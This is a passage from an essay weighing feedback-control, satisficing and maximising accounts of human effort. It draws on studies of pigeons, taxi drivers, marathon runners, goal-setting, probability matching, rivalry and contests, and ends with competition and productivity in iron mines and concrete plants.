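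The heart responds to things other than effort, such as anxiety, so a blood pressure reading can't show whether a person has tried exactly as hard as she needed to. Richter (2015) therefore had people squeeze a handgrip to a required force. They squeezed harder when the requirement was higher, as Brehm predicted, but used more force than they needed. A little extra makes sense for someone who can't judge her own grip exactly, in case she falls short, but strictly speaking it wastes energy.

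The theory explains the coffee card less well. The tenth coffee is no harder to buy than the second, so if the free coffee is worth the same throughout, effort should be constant. Explaining why customers speed up requires the further assumption, proposed by Heath and colleagues, that the reward becomes more valuable as it gets closer.

### Effort that matches the payoff

Some of the most precise evidence for proportional effort comes from pigeons, but the proportion has nothing to do with error. Richard Herrnstein (1961) gave pigeons two keys to peck, each of which made food available at irregular intervals. The birds divided their pecks between the keys in nearly the same proportion as the food they got from them. If one key supplied two-thirds of the food, it got about two-thirds of the pecks. Herrnstein's matching law states this as

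B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks at the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the amounts of food obtained from them.

The matching law contains no reference value, so it doesn't describe a bird that is trying to get a certain amount of food. In some cases it also predicts the opposite of Powers's model. In his model, an animal presses a lever more when each press yields less food, because it is trying to keep its intake constant. The matching law predicts that an animal will shift effort away from an activity that starts to yield little. Both can be true of one animal if hunger determines how much it works in total and the matching law describes how it divides that work.

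Matching might still be a form of maximising. On Herrnstein's schedules, food that has become available at a key stays there until the bird pecks it, so a bird that never visited the poorer key would leave food uncollected. A bird can get close to the most food possible by spending most of its time at the richer key and occasionally checking the other. To separate the two theories, researchers needed an experiment in which an animal that matched would get less food than one that maximised.

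In James Mazur's 1981 experiment, a single timer set up payoffs, assigned each at random to one of two keys, and then stopped until the bird had collected it. A payoff was a short period in which the keys went dark, sometimes with food, and Mazur varied how often each key's dark periods included food. Since an uncollected payoff at the poor key held up all the later ones, the best policy was to keep checking both keys equally, however rarely one of them gave food.

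A simplified version shows how much food a bird can lose by doing otherwise. Suppose a bird pecks once a second, choosing a key at random each time, and the timer takes 10 seconds on average to set up a payoff. If the bird pecks both keys equally, it needs 2 more seconds on average to find the payoff, or 12 in all. Now suppose payoffs are equally likely at either key but nine times as large at one. A bird that matches makes only a tenth of its pecks at the poor key, so a payoff waiting there takes 10 seconds on average to find. The average search across both keys rises to about 5.6 seconds, and the bird gets 23% less food than if it had pecked them equally.

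Mazur's pigeons still matched, shifting their pecks towards the key that gave more food even though this slowed the supply from both. Herrnstein's explanation of matching was that animals compare how much reward each activity has been giving and move towards the better one, without working out how the move will affect their total. A bird can do this with only a running average for each key, whereas a maximiser would have to know how its pecks affect the supply of food.

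William Baum showed in the 1970s that animals usually divide their effort somewhat more evenly than the matching law predicts, and people vary much more than pigeons do. People also follow instructions and form theories about the equipment, so when their results depart from matching, the reason may be what they thought the experimenter wanted. Mazur's experiment is good evidence that proportional allocation can persist when it brings no benefit, but not that people divide their working week this way.

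### Stopping at a target

Taxi drivers have more freedom than most workers to decide when to stop, so they are useful for testing the claim that people stop working once they reach a target. Suppose a driver wants to earn $200 a day. On a slow day she makes $20 an hour and works 10 hours, and on a busy day she makes $25 an hour and works 8. If she instead worked 8 hours on the slow day and 10 on the busy day, she would earn $410 rather than $400 for the same 18 hours. A maximising driver should therefore work longer on busy days, when she earns more per hour.

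Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler (1997) found in three samples of trip records that New York taxi drivers tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. The relationship was statistically significant in two of the samples. For inexperienced drivers, the elasticity of hours with respect to hourly earnings averaged about −1, so they worked about 10% fewer hours on a day when hourly earnings were 10% higher, as they would if they stopped at a fixed daily income target.

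The hourly wage is a day's earnings divided by its hours, so any mistake in the recorded hours also distorts the wage, in the opposite direction. If a driver earns $200 in 10 hours but the record says 8, she appears to have worked a short day at $25 an hour. If it says 12, she appears to have worked a long day at under $17. Errors like these create a negative relationship between wages and hours even if no driver has a target. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' wages on the same day.

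Henry Farber (2015) had far better data, drawn from electronic records of every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013. He found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, whether or not they could have predicted this. The chance that a driver would stop depended strongly on how long she had been working and at most weakly on how much she had made. Drivers also got better over time at working when earnings were high, and those who responded least to earnings were more likely to leave the job.

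Farber's results rule out a strict daily target for most drivers, but a target could still have some influence. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô (2021) found in New York data that money earned late in a shift makes a driver more likely to stop, while money earned early has much less effect. They explain this by proposing that a driver's expectations adapt during the day, which would make them an aspiration level that shifts over hours. Extra money early in the shift raises the total she expects to earn, while extra money near the end comes too late to raise it.

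Evidence for targets is much clearer among marathon runners. Eric Allen, Patricia Dechow, Devin Pope and George Wu (2017) analysed nearly 9.8 million finishing times and found far more just under round numbers such as four hours than just over them. They attributed this partly to how runners planned the race and partly to changes in effort near the finish. Prizes, pacesetters and qualifying times for other races did not explain the pattern.

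Runners who finish just under four hours have responded to a target, but they could be following any of several rules. A satisficer would speed up just enough to reach the target. A proportional controller would run faster the further behind schedule it was, so the runner with the most time to make up should run the last stretch fastest. On the goal-gradient account, a runner who is 30 seconds behind with 2 kilometres to go should make more effort than one who is 10 minutes behind. Brehm's theory predicts the same, since the second runner can't reach four hours whatever she does. Distinguishing these accounts requires comparing runners' pace late in the race with how far behind they were, because the number of 3:59 finishes isn't enough by itself.

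People also set such targets for themselves. Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal Bests as Reference Points*, studied online chess players, whose ratings change with every game. Players tried harder when they were just short of their highest rating ever and were less motivated after beating it. In Carver and Scheier's control theory of motivation, as Schiavone (2022) summarises it, people increase their effort when they are below a standard and shift it to something else when they are above. The chess players fit that description, but when they were below their highest rating, they tried hardest if the error was small.

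### The hopeless rescue

Vaniver's strongest example for the proportional controller was an audience that expected a robot to try to save someone from falling into a hole even when the robot knew it would fail. None of the other three rules supports the attempt. Under Brehm's theory, a rescuer who is certain of failing makes no effort. Under the matching law, she has no reason to spend time on an activity that has never been rewarded. A rule for stopping at a target doesn't specify what she should do when she can't reach it.

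But it is hard to be certain in the second or two before somebody falls, which was the commenter's first point in reply to Vaniver. Suppose a rescuer values a life at 1,000 units and loses 5 by attempting a rescue. If she is maximising, she should try whenever the chance of success is above 0.5%, and nobody at the edge of a hole can tell 0.5% from zero. Brehm's theory similarly implies that she should try extremely hard until she is sure that a rescue is impossible, because a life is worth a great deal of effort.

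The commenter also mentioned embarrassment at not being seen to try, and research on the moral value of effort supports this. *The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker et al., 2023) reports eight studies, with 5,502 participants, on judgements about paid work, fitness and charity fundraising. Participants thought people who tried harder were morally better, and gave them more money, even when the extra effort produced nothing. In one scenario, they admired a man for continuing to do a job that software could do just as well. The pattern also appeared in South Korea and France. Celniker and colleagues suggest that people use effort as a sign of who would make a reliable partner.

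If observers give credit for useless effort, a rescuer who cares what they think has an ordinary reason to make some. The same finding may explain the audience's reaction better than the rescuer's behaviour, because the people at the talk were judging a robot rather than attempting a rescue, and a robot that stands still while a person falls looks like a bad partner. However, Celniker and colleagues did not study rescues, and they measured what people think of effort rather than how hard people try.

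The commenter's remaining reason, that people would think badly of themselves for not trying, is the hardest to separate from Vaniver's. A person who wants to be the sort who tries will try even when she is alone and has no hope. One could say she is correcting an error in her self-image, but then her effort should depend on the size of that error, not on the depth of the hole.

Whether she *ought* to try is a separate question, which we can't settle with a formula that sets effort equal to k times the error. Someone who cares only about results can still recommend a habit of trying, for the same reason that Thorstad could defend a method without defending each choice made with it. If a rescuer who feels certain of failing is wrong once in 200 times, always trying saves one life in 200 attempts, which is just enough to offset the burden of those attempts at the values above.

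A proportional controller would also behave in ways that few people would recognise as a rescue. It would keep reaching into the hole after the person had hit the bottom, because its error would be as large as before. It would also use twice as much effort when two people were falling as when one was, even if rescue was equally hopeless in both cases.

An experimenter could test this safely by measuring how hard people squeeze a handgrip to save characters in a game. Some participants would play alone and others in front of an audience, and all would first learn through practice that the grip does nothing in certain rounds. If they stop squeezing in those rounds, that would support Brehm's account. If only those with an audience keep squeezing, they are probably avoiding embarrassment. If Vaniver's account is right, people playing alone should also keep squeezing, and squeeze harder when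 more characters are about to fall.

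## Whether people need outside pressure to maximise

An audience that would think badly of someone for standing still at the edge of a hole puts pressure on her from outside. The commenter in the 2015 exchange thought that people generally need another kind of outside pressure, competition, before they will maximise. The commenter put this in a couple of sentences, but the argument has four steps:

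1. People consist mostly of negative feedback loops.
2. Such a loop holds a value steady and does not push it ever higher.
3. To maximise something, a person therefore needs her reference value to keep rising.
4. Competition raises it from outside.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but the argument is much weaker if people often maximise without a rival, or if having a rival often makes no difference.

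The best evidence for the first step comes from people tracking things by hand, and nobody has shown that the same kind of loop governs a career or a friendship. But the argument could rest on the weaker claim that people usually stop once things are good enough, as most participants did in Caplin and colleagues' experiment with written-out sums. If so, it is still reasonable to ask what makes people go further.

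### Drives without an upper limit

The second step is true of a loop whose reference value is fixed and within reach. But when the reference value is very high or rises, effort can continue without a rival. A controller with a reference value of 1,000 cm fills its tank at full power for hours. March and Simon's agent keeps striving because its aspirations drift a little above its present reward, and the woman who enters a half-marathon after her first 10 kilometres has raised her own reference value.

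The commenter's fast-food example also raises a problem for the argument. If no feedback loop detects an excess of rich food, a person can keep eating more of it without competing against anyone, so the pressure doesn't have to come from outside.

The drive probably does have an upper limit. A man who eats too many burgers still stops after two or three and comes back the next day. He behaves as if his reference value for rich food is too high. Keramati and Gutkin's animals behaved the same way when the taste of food carried a bonus.

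Money is a better candidate, because people can always want more of it. But how much they want depends partly on what others have. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at a school of public health to choose between earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both places. About half chose the smaller income. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many people set their reference value for income partly by what others earn, which the commenter's argument depends on.

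The third step equates "ever higher" with "highest". A cook who tries a soup with 1, 2 and 3 grams of salt and finds that 2 grams tastes best has maximised the taste, and a steadily rising reference value for salt would have ruined the soup. Conversely, a runner who adds a kilometre to her target every week has a rising reference value, but she never checks whether cycling would make her fitter. Competition might therefore make people increase some quantity without making them any better at finding the best option.

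### Two rivals who want to be ahead

In an invented example of how competition could create outside pressure, two rivals each aim for the other's level of performance plus a margin, m. Both start at 10, and in each period each closes half the gap between her current level and her target.

| Period | Both want to be 2 ahead | Both want to be level | A wants to be 2 ahead, B wants to be level |
|---|---|---|---|
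| 0 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| 1 | 11 and 11 | 10 and 10 | 11 and 10 |
| 2 | 12 and 12 | 10 and 10 | 11.5 and 10.5 |
| 3 | 13 and 13 | 10 and 10 | 12 and 11 |
| 4 | 14 and 14 | 10 and 10 | 12.5 and 11.5 |

When m is 2, each rival is always 2 short of her target, so both rise by 1 a period for as long as the rule applies. When m is 0, neither has an error, so neither moves. As in the bidding war, each rival uses negative feedback throughout. If one of them stayed at 10, the other would go to 11, 11.5 and 11.75 and settle at 12.

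If A and B have the same margin, they climb only if each wants to be ahead. If their margins differ, they can climb even if only one wants to be ahead. In the last column, A wants to be 2 ahead and B wants to draw level, and they climb because these aims are incompatible. If B were happy to be 2 behind, they would settle at 11 and 9 after a single period.

Performance climbs, but it may cost more than it earns. Suppose a prize of 100 goes to the higher performer in each period, with ties shared, and each unit of performance costs 1 per period. At level 10, each rival gets 50 and spends 10, leaving 40. After 40 periods, both are at level 50, so each still gets 50 but spends all of it. An agent that maximised its payoff would take the cost into account, but these rivals respond only to the gap.

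The example also assumes that rivals respond strongly to each other. Data on powerlifters, who declare the weight of their first attempt before a competition starts, suggest a much weaker response. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024), which uses 267,342 observations, found that lifters chose heavier first attempts when the competitors next to them in the lifting order had better personal bests. Each extra 10 kg of this pressure went with a first attempt about 1.1 kg heavier if the rival was just below the lifter in the order and 0.7 kg heavier if the rival was just above. If we read these figures as gains, they are around 0.1 rather than 0.5, and with a gain of 0.1 the two rivals would rise by only 0.2 a period. The paper describes this pattern without claiming to prove that rivals cause heavier attempts, and lifters can declare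 a heavier weight more easily than they can lift it.

A runner in a real race learns how fast other people can go, may win a prize, and has someone to beat. Each of these could make her run faster, but only the rivalry is specific to the commenter's argument. To find out which of them matters, researchers have to study people who have one without the others.

### Aiming at a number

Goal-setting research has studied people who have a high reference value but no rival. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham compared people who had a specific, difficult goal with people told to do their best, which is an instruction to maximise. Yet the people with a specific goal usually did better, by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations in the meta-analyses that Locke and Latham cite. This means that the average person with a specific goal outperformed about 66% to 79% of those told to do their best.

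In an early field study, Latham and James Baldes (1975) worked with drivers who carried logs to a mill. When told to do their best, the drivers loaded their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. The researchers then gave them a goal of 94%. Loads rose to about 80% in the first month, fell to 70% in the second, and then stayed around 90%. The study had no control group, so something else may have contributed, but the company had not changed the drivers' pay.

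Later evidence suggests a smaller effect in the same direction. Tracy Epton, Sinead Currie and Christopher Armitage (2017) combined 384 tests of goal-setting, covering 16,523 participants, and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations. Goals worked better when they were difficult and when people set them publicly. Outside pressure may therefore help, though with a public goal it comes from an audience rather than a competitor.

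These results support one part of the commenter's view. People seem to need a definite reference value, which an open-ended instruction to maximise doesn't provide. But a manager, an experimenter or the person herself can provide one just as well as a rival can. The log drivers had a fixed target, so they could achieve a great deal by satisficing with a high aspiration level.

Goals can also misdirect effort. Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman (1989) had about 1,000 US Air Force trainees learn a simulated air traffic control task, and found that a specific performance goal hurt trainees who were still working out how to do it. Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma (2004) had people make words out of jumbled letters and report their own scores. Those who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores than people told simply to do their best, especially when they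 had narrowly missed it. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez and colleagues, 2009) argued that researchers had oversold goals and neglected such harms. Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied on anecdotes and badly chosen goals. Both sides could accept that a numerical goal makes people work harder on whatever it measures, but that doesn't mean it makes them maximise what they or their employers care about.

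### Learning to maximise alone

In some simple tasks, people fail to maximise at first and then learn to. Suppose a light comes on at the top of a screen two-thirds of the time and at the bottom one-third, in random order, and someone has to predict where it will appear next. She should always say "top", which makes her right 66.7% of the time. Many people instead say "top" only about two-thirds of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. They are right 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 of the time, or 55.6%.

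This is even harder to defend than the matching of Herrnstein's pigeons, which had some reason to check the poorer key. A wrong guess about the light earns nothing and doesn't make the next light any more likely to be at the bottom.

Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, gave people large financial rewards, regular and meaningful feedback, and a lot of practice. In each of their three experiments, large proportions of participants ended up choosing the likelier option every time. Money, feedback and practice all contributed. Nobody had a rival, so this is a fairly direct counterexample to the claim that people need one in order to maximise, at least for a problem with two options and a rule that is easy to state.

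Practice may improve people's choices even when it is unrewarded. In Tunney and Shanks's *A Re-Examination of Melioration and Rational Choice* (2002), participants chose repeatedly between an option that paid more at once and one that led to higher payoffs later. They behaved as rational choice theory predicts when the options differed in payoff size, but when the options differed in payoff probability, they tended to take whichever was better at that moment, as Mazur's pigeons did. Practice without rewards was enough to overcome this tendency.

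People may match probabilities because they answer an easier question than the one they face. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, suggest that someone who knows a green light comes on three times in four quickly comes to expect three greens in the next four trials, and then guesses green three times and red once. Three is a reasonable prediction of the number of greens, but guessing green every time would be right more often on average. If Koehler and James are right, people who match need to notice this better rule, and a competitor would help only if watching her revealed it to them.

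Other people match because they suspect a pattern. Anyone who found one would predict every light correctly, and two-thirds of their guesses would be "top" and one-third "bottom". Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell (2020), in *Maximizing as satisficing*, tested this with 81 people working alone and 81 in groups of three. The order was random for 288 trials, and for another 288 a sequence of 12 outcomes repeated 24 times. Each correct guess earned a person two cents. In the random part, always choosing the likelier side would earn about €3.84 and matching about €3.20, a difference of only €0.64.

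The groups did as well as the best individuals in the random part, but no better than the average individual when there was a pattern to find. Recordings of their discussions help explain why. In 24 of the 27 groups, somebody proposed always choosing the likelier side, and in nine groups somebody said that any pattern would be too complicated or too much work to find. Schulze and colleagues concluded that some groups had settled on the likelier side because it was good enough. So a person who always picks the likelier side may be a maximiser who has understood that the order is random, or a satisficer who has given up looking for a pattern. Both would make the same choices in the random part.

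### Raising the stakes

If people fail to maximise only because they aren't trying hard enough, a large enough reward should make them maximise. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Depending on the condition, a correct answer earned 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income. The students also answered other questions for no bonus.

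The questions all had correct answers that people often miss. One was a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle that Thorstad discussed. Another described a disease that 1% of women have and a test that detects it 80% of the time but gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about a 7.8% chance of having the disease, because healthy women far outnumber those who have it, but people usually guess far higher.

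Students spent about 40% longer on each question when a month's income depended on it, but their answers barely improved. In five of the six tasks, error rates with ordinary and very high stakes were statistically indistinguishable. Even the students playing for 13,000 shillings made errors 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. Only puzzles like the bat and ball showed a clear improvement, of about 0.2 standard deviations. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and graduate-level students to predict the results. On average, they expected the ordinary bonus to improve performance by 25% over no bonus, and the very high bonus to improve it by another 25%.

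In the notation of the first section, the students increased u, but x = f(u) hardly changed. Thinking harder about the disease question doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to combine the percentages. The students may have sensed this, since those with high stakes were no more confident in their answers than the others.

Money did help in the light-guessing experiments, where people made the same choice hundreds of times and saw the result each time. In Nairobi, each student answered only two questions for a bonus, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes. Rewards seem to increase effort, while feedback helps people learn where effort is useful. A prize can help someone who lacks only motivation, and perhaps a rival can too. But the Nairobi results give no reason to think that a rival would improve answers to the disease question when a bonus of a month's income did not.

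### Performing against someone else

The most direct test of the fourth step is whether people do better when they compete. In *The competition–performance relation*, Murayama and Elliot (2012) report a meta-analysis that found no noteworthy relationship between competition and performance. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Competition makes people want to do better than others, which improves their performance, but it also makes them want to avoid doing worse than others, which harms it. A second meta-analysis and three new studies showed the same pattern.

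Both kinds of competitor take their reference value from somebody else, as the commenter would expect. But the two-rival example cannot explain the harm. A competitor who only wants not to fall behind has a margin of 0, and in the example she stands still when level and catches up when behind, but never gets worse. To explain why real people get worse, we have to add something like anxiety, which takes up attention they need for the task.

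The average also depends on what people were doing in the comparison group. David W. Johnson and colleagues criticised Murayama and Elliot's definitions of competition and their choice of control group, and Murayama and Elliot replied in the same journal. An earlier meta-analysis led by Johnson found that people achieved more when they cooperated, or competed as members of a group, than when they competed as individuals. The two meta-analyses don't necessarily conflict, because someone who does worse competing than cooperating might still do better competing than working alone.

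One physiological result resembles the one from Nairobi. Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson, in *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, randomly assigned 115 people to play a risk-taking card game with or without competition. The competitors showed more sympathetic arousal, the bodily response researchers used to test Brehm's theory, but competition had no average effect on how much risk people took.

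Competition against a particular person may be different. *Rivalry and performance* (2022) combined 28 results from 18 papers, with 26,215 observations, and looked only at rivals with a longstanding relationship. Rivalry was associated with better performance, more reliably for individuals than for groups. This is the best support for the commenter in the research on individuals. But people don't acquire rivals at random. Two runners who keep meeting near the front of a race are likely to become rivals because both are fast and ambitious, which could explain a difference in performance with and without rivals unless a study rules it out. The effect may also vary among rivals. In *When Rivalry Backfires*, Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2025) studied 4.6 million encounters between 16,846 programmers in coding contests, and proposed that whether rivalry does harm depends on the programmer's skill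 and on how much status is at risk.

The commenter's model also implies that people work harder when they are behind, because their error is larger. Jonah Berger and Devin Pope (2011) found something like this in basketball, where teams slightly behind at half-time were more likely to win. But Bouke Klein Teeselink and colleagues (2023) found no such effect in Australian football, American football or rugby. In basketball, they found it only in the professional seasons that Berger and Pope had studied, not in other seasons or in the women's professional league.

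*The dynamics of competition and decision-making* (Morgan, Neal and Ballard, 2024) describes an experiment in which people played a dice game and received false scores. Being ahead increased their motivation early in the game but reduced it near the end. A proportional controller would ease off whenever it was ahead, so it matches only the late decrease. The early increase makes more sense if an early lead persuades people that they can win.

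In their own experiment, Morgan and colleagues had 66 students judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, in 52 short rounds against a computer opponent. Their model separates how fast a player takes in information, which they treat as effort, from how much information she wants before she answers. Without that distinction, a player who falls behind and starts guessing quickly could look like she was trying harder. Students who started six points behind won 31% of their rounds, compared with 83% for those who started six points ahead, so any extra effort from being behind was far from enough to make up the difference.

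Competitors also look ahead, which a loop that responds only to the present gap cannot do. According to *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), the stronger player in a knockout match performs worse when the winner will face a stronger opponent next. A maximiser might well do the same, since winning is worth less to someone who expects to lose the next match. The paper also argues that a closely matched opponent puts pressure on the stronger player in particular, which can make her play worse. In the two-rival example, by contrast, the climb is steadiest when the rivals are closely matched.

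### When competition shortens the search

So far "maximising" has meant performing as well as possible. In Simon's sense, it means examining the options and taking the best one. Competition can have the opposite effect on this kind of maximising from the one the commenter described. In *Rivals in the dark*, Phillips and colleagues (2014) had people sample uncertain options before choosing one, either alone or against competitors who could choose first. Competition drastically reduced how much they sampled. Simulations in the paper showed that searching very little is a good policy for someone who expects others to choose quickly, or doesn't know how long they will wait.

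Suppose a tenant has found a flat that she values at 70 and has time to view one more, which is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The viewing costs her 2. If nobody else is looking, the better of the two flats will be worth 74.5 on average, so she gains 2.5 after the cost of the viewing. If there is a one in four chance that another tenant takes the first flat in the meantime, leaving her with whatever she finds, her average after the cost is 66.4. That is less than 70, so she should take the first flat without viewing the second.

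A maximiser who faces competition keeps the same aim, but her rivals make waiting riskier, so an observer might mistake her for a satisficer. *Adaptive Exploration Under Competitive Pressure* (Markant et al., 2018) describes this as a balance between learning more about the options and the risk of losing the best one to someone else. Competition in a flat-hunt or a job market may therefore make people try harder while comparing fewer options.

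Competition can even make probability matching the best policy. Suppose three people each choose one of two doors, and those who pick the correct door split €9 equally. The money is behind the left door two-thirds of the time and behind the right door otherwise. If all three choose left, each gets €2 on average. If one of them switches to the right, all three get €3 on average. The group is then probability matching, because two-thirds of its members choose the door that is correct two-thirds of the time.

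Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015), in *Of matchers and maximizers*, set up competitive tasks, some of which rewarded matching and others always choosing the likelier option. Participants learned from their results to use whichever strategy worked better, so having a competitor did not in itself push them towards either one.

### Paying too much to win

Economists have studied competitive effort most precisely in contests where people spend money to win a prize. In a common version, two people compete for a prize of 100, and each person's chance of winning is her share of the total spending. If she spends x and her rival spends y, her expected payoff is

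100x/(x + y) − x.

Spending one more unit is worthwhile for a player as long as it raises her expected winnings by more than 1. If both players maximise their payoff and expect the other to do so, each spends 25. Each then wins half the time and makes 25 on average. Both would do better if they both spent almost nothing, but then either could gain by spending more.

Roman Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 such experiments and found that people typically spent much more than this, with a median excess of 72%. In the two-player contest, that would mean each player spends 43 and makes only 7 on average. If her rival spends 43, a player who cares only about money should cut her own spending to about 23, which would raise her expected payoff to about 12.

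People may overspend because they misjudge their chances, but they also seem to value winning itself. Sheremeta (2010) offered participants a prize worth nothing. More than 40% still spent money trying to win it, and those who did also tended to spend more in the contests with real prizes.

These contests are the commenter's clearest example of competition pushing people to do more. But the people who spend 43 are further from maximising their payoff than if they had spent 25. We could describe them as maximising some mixture of money and the pleasure of winning, but they are maximisers only in the weak sense unless we measure that pleasure separately. The contest with a worthless prize is a first step towards measuring it. If the aim is to maximise the payoff, some of these people need less outside pressure.

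### Whether people should be maximisers

The reader who asked the commenter why people should be maximisers may have been asking why we would expect them to be. Natural selection is one possible reason, since it favours whatever leaves the most descendants. But it acts only on differences among animals that exist, so an animal can outdo its rivals and still fall far short of the best possible. Simon's foraging organism survived without comparing one meal with another. Whether markets put more pressure on firms to maximise is a separate question.

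The question can also mean whether people would be better off as maximisers, which depends on what they would maximise. Competition works most easily on things that people can rank, such as marks, sales and kilograms lifted. A student who competes with her classmates for the top mark in chemistry may neglect her French, her sleep and her friends, which aren't ranked. If she cares about all four, the rivalry has raised one reference value but not the others, and she will put more into chemistry than she would have chosen to. She might have stopped at a decent mark if she had weighed everything she cares about, though her teacher might then have told her that she needed some competition.

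## Whether competition makes firms maximise

A student can settle for a decent mark in chemistry for years, but a firm whose costs are far above its rivals' may go bankrupt. Economists have often concluded that competition makes firms maximise, whatever it does to people. The claim can mean any of these things:

- Competition makes managers and workers try harder.
- Competition removes firms that do not maximise profit.
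- Competition makes a market produce the results it would produce if everyone in it maximised.

If competition only removes firms, the survivors may be maximisers even though competition did not cause any firm to start maximising. A market could also produce the right results even if none of its firms maximise.

### Slack inside the firm

The economist John Hicks remarked in 1935 that the best thing about a monopoly is the quiet life. Leibenstein (1966) argued in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* that economists had neglected the losses from that quiet life by concentrating on allocative inefficiency, the loss when goods and resources do not go where people value them most. He thought firms lose much more through X-inefficiency, his term for getting too little out of the workers and machines they already have.

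Suppose a product costs $10 to make and 100 people would buy it at that price. A monopolist charges $11 and sells only 90. The ten people who go without would have gained about 50 cents each, so the allocative loss is $5. If slack management also adds 50 cents to the cost of each unit sold, it wastes $45, nine times as much. Leibenstein, in *This Week's Citation Classic*, put this second kind of waste, which he called X-inefficiency, at up to 30 times allocative inefficiency in some cases. He attributed it to incomplete employment contracts, people having some choice over their effort, and firms not maximising profit.

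Perelman (2011) recounts in *Retrospectives* that Leibenstein thought firms were unlikely to use their resources efficiently without strong competitive pressure, and that George Stigler led the attack on him. Stigler thought that "motivation" was no substitute for economic reasoning. A monopolist keeps every dollar it saves, so why would it care less about costs than a firm with rivals?

Economists have since found answers that do not require anyone to stop maximising. An owner may be unable to tell whether her manager is lazy or the work is expensive unless she has rivals whose costs she can compare with her own. Competition can also make bankruptcy more likely, which gives a manager a reason to work harder. It can also change how much a firm gains by cutting its costs. If productivity rises when rivals appear, the reason may therefore be that maximisers have better information or different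 incentives.

### The iron mines

For nearly a century, the iron mines around the Great Lakes had no foreign competitors in their local steel market, because shipping ore there from abroad cost too much. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) describes what happened when the mines lost this protection. In the late 1970s, Brazilian ore delivered to Chicago would have cost over 20% more than local ore. By the early 1980s, after steel production had collapsed in Europe and on the American coasts, it would have cost over 20% less.

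Output per hour in the American and Canadian mines had hardly changed in a decade, then doubled within a few years. Schmitz examined the records of eight mines in Minnesota to find out whether output per hour had risen because the worst mines closed. Closures never accounted for more than 7% of the gain since 1980, and improvements within mines always accounted for at least 73%. New technology and better-educated workers contributed little.

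Most of the gain came from changes in which workers could do which tasks. Before the crisis, a machine operator could not make even a simple repair. She had to wait for a repair worker, who might be unable to help if the job belonged to one of the nearly 30 other repair classifications. After the crisis, operators made more of the repairs themselves. At the largest Minnesota mine, repair staff fell from about half of all employees to a quarter, while total employment halved and output returned to its earlier level.

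*Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity* (Galdon-Sanchez and Schmitz, 2003) compared countries and found that productivity rose sharply where iron mines came under competitive pressure but changed little in Australia and Brazil, where they did not. This is good evidence that competition can make people in a firm do better. But the mines did not become maximisers. National, one of the Minnesota mines, faced closure again in 1993. New owners bought it on condition that work rules change again, and its productivity rose sharply again. If the mine had been doing as well as it could after the first crisis, it would have had much less left to gain. Its history looks more like satisficing, with a search for improvements each time its survival was in doubt.

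Such a search could also start without a foreign rival. The Australian mine Robe River was not in crisis in 1986, when new owners replaced its senior managers and abolished the restrictive work rules. Over the next five years, its production rose by about 75% and output per worker tripled. Other Australian mines did not make the same changes until many years later.

Schmitz could only suggest why the mines had not changed earlier. Workers might have valued idle time, but that would not explain the idle machines, which he compared to "money being flushed down the toilet". Perhaps managers, repair workers and operators could not agree on how to divide the savings, or did not trust one another to keep an agreement. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013, revised June 2026) models the case as one in which firms and unions share a surplus. If this is right, each group may have carefully protected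 its own share while the mine as a whole wasted money, so the firm's failure to maximise would not show whether anyone in it was maximising.

Schmitz's argument is weaker where he has no separate measure of competition. American railways kept most of their restrictive work rules after deregulation in the 1980s, and he infers from this that competition can't have increased much. But if we measure competition by how firms respond to it, no firm could count as failing to respond.

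### Concrete plants

The mines are one unusually dramatic case. In *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2020) divided the United States into 348 areas and compared local markets for ready-mix concrete, using the manufacturing censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992. Concrete starts to harden as soon as it is in the lorry, so a plant competes mainly with others nearby. The censuses recorded output in cubic yards. If they had recorded only revenue, a plant without rivals could have looked more productive just because it charged more.

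Plants in more competitive markets were more productive. This could be because competition closes the least productive plants or because it makes every plant more productive. Suppose five plants produce 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 cubic yards for each hour of work, an average of 6. The average rises to 7 if the two worst plants close or if every plant produces one more yard, but the best plant improves only in the second case. Backus therefore looked at whether competition was associated with higher productivity only among the weakest plants or among plants at all levels of productivity. He also checked whether customers moved to the better plants more readily in competitive markets, and modelled each plant's decision to close.

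All three methods indicated that the plants themselves became more productive. None showed that competition made less productive plants more likely to close, even though about a third of plants disappeared between one census and the next. Less productive plants did close more often overall, but this tendency did not vary enough with competition to explain the pattern.

So in both industries competition seems to have raised productivity more by improving firms than by weeding out weak ones. Backus found some signs that plants in competitive markets were more specialised and used more management. But a more productive plant may still not make the best possible use of its resources, and we cannot infer from its productivity how its managers reached their decisions. The results support the view that competition raises effort or attention, but they do not settle whether it produces maximisers.

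### Running to stay in place

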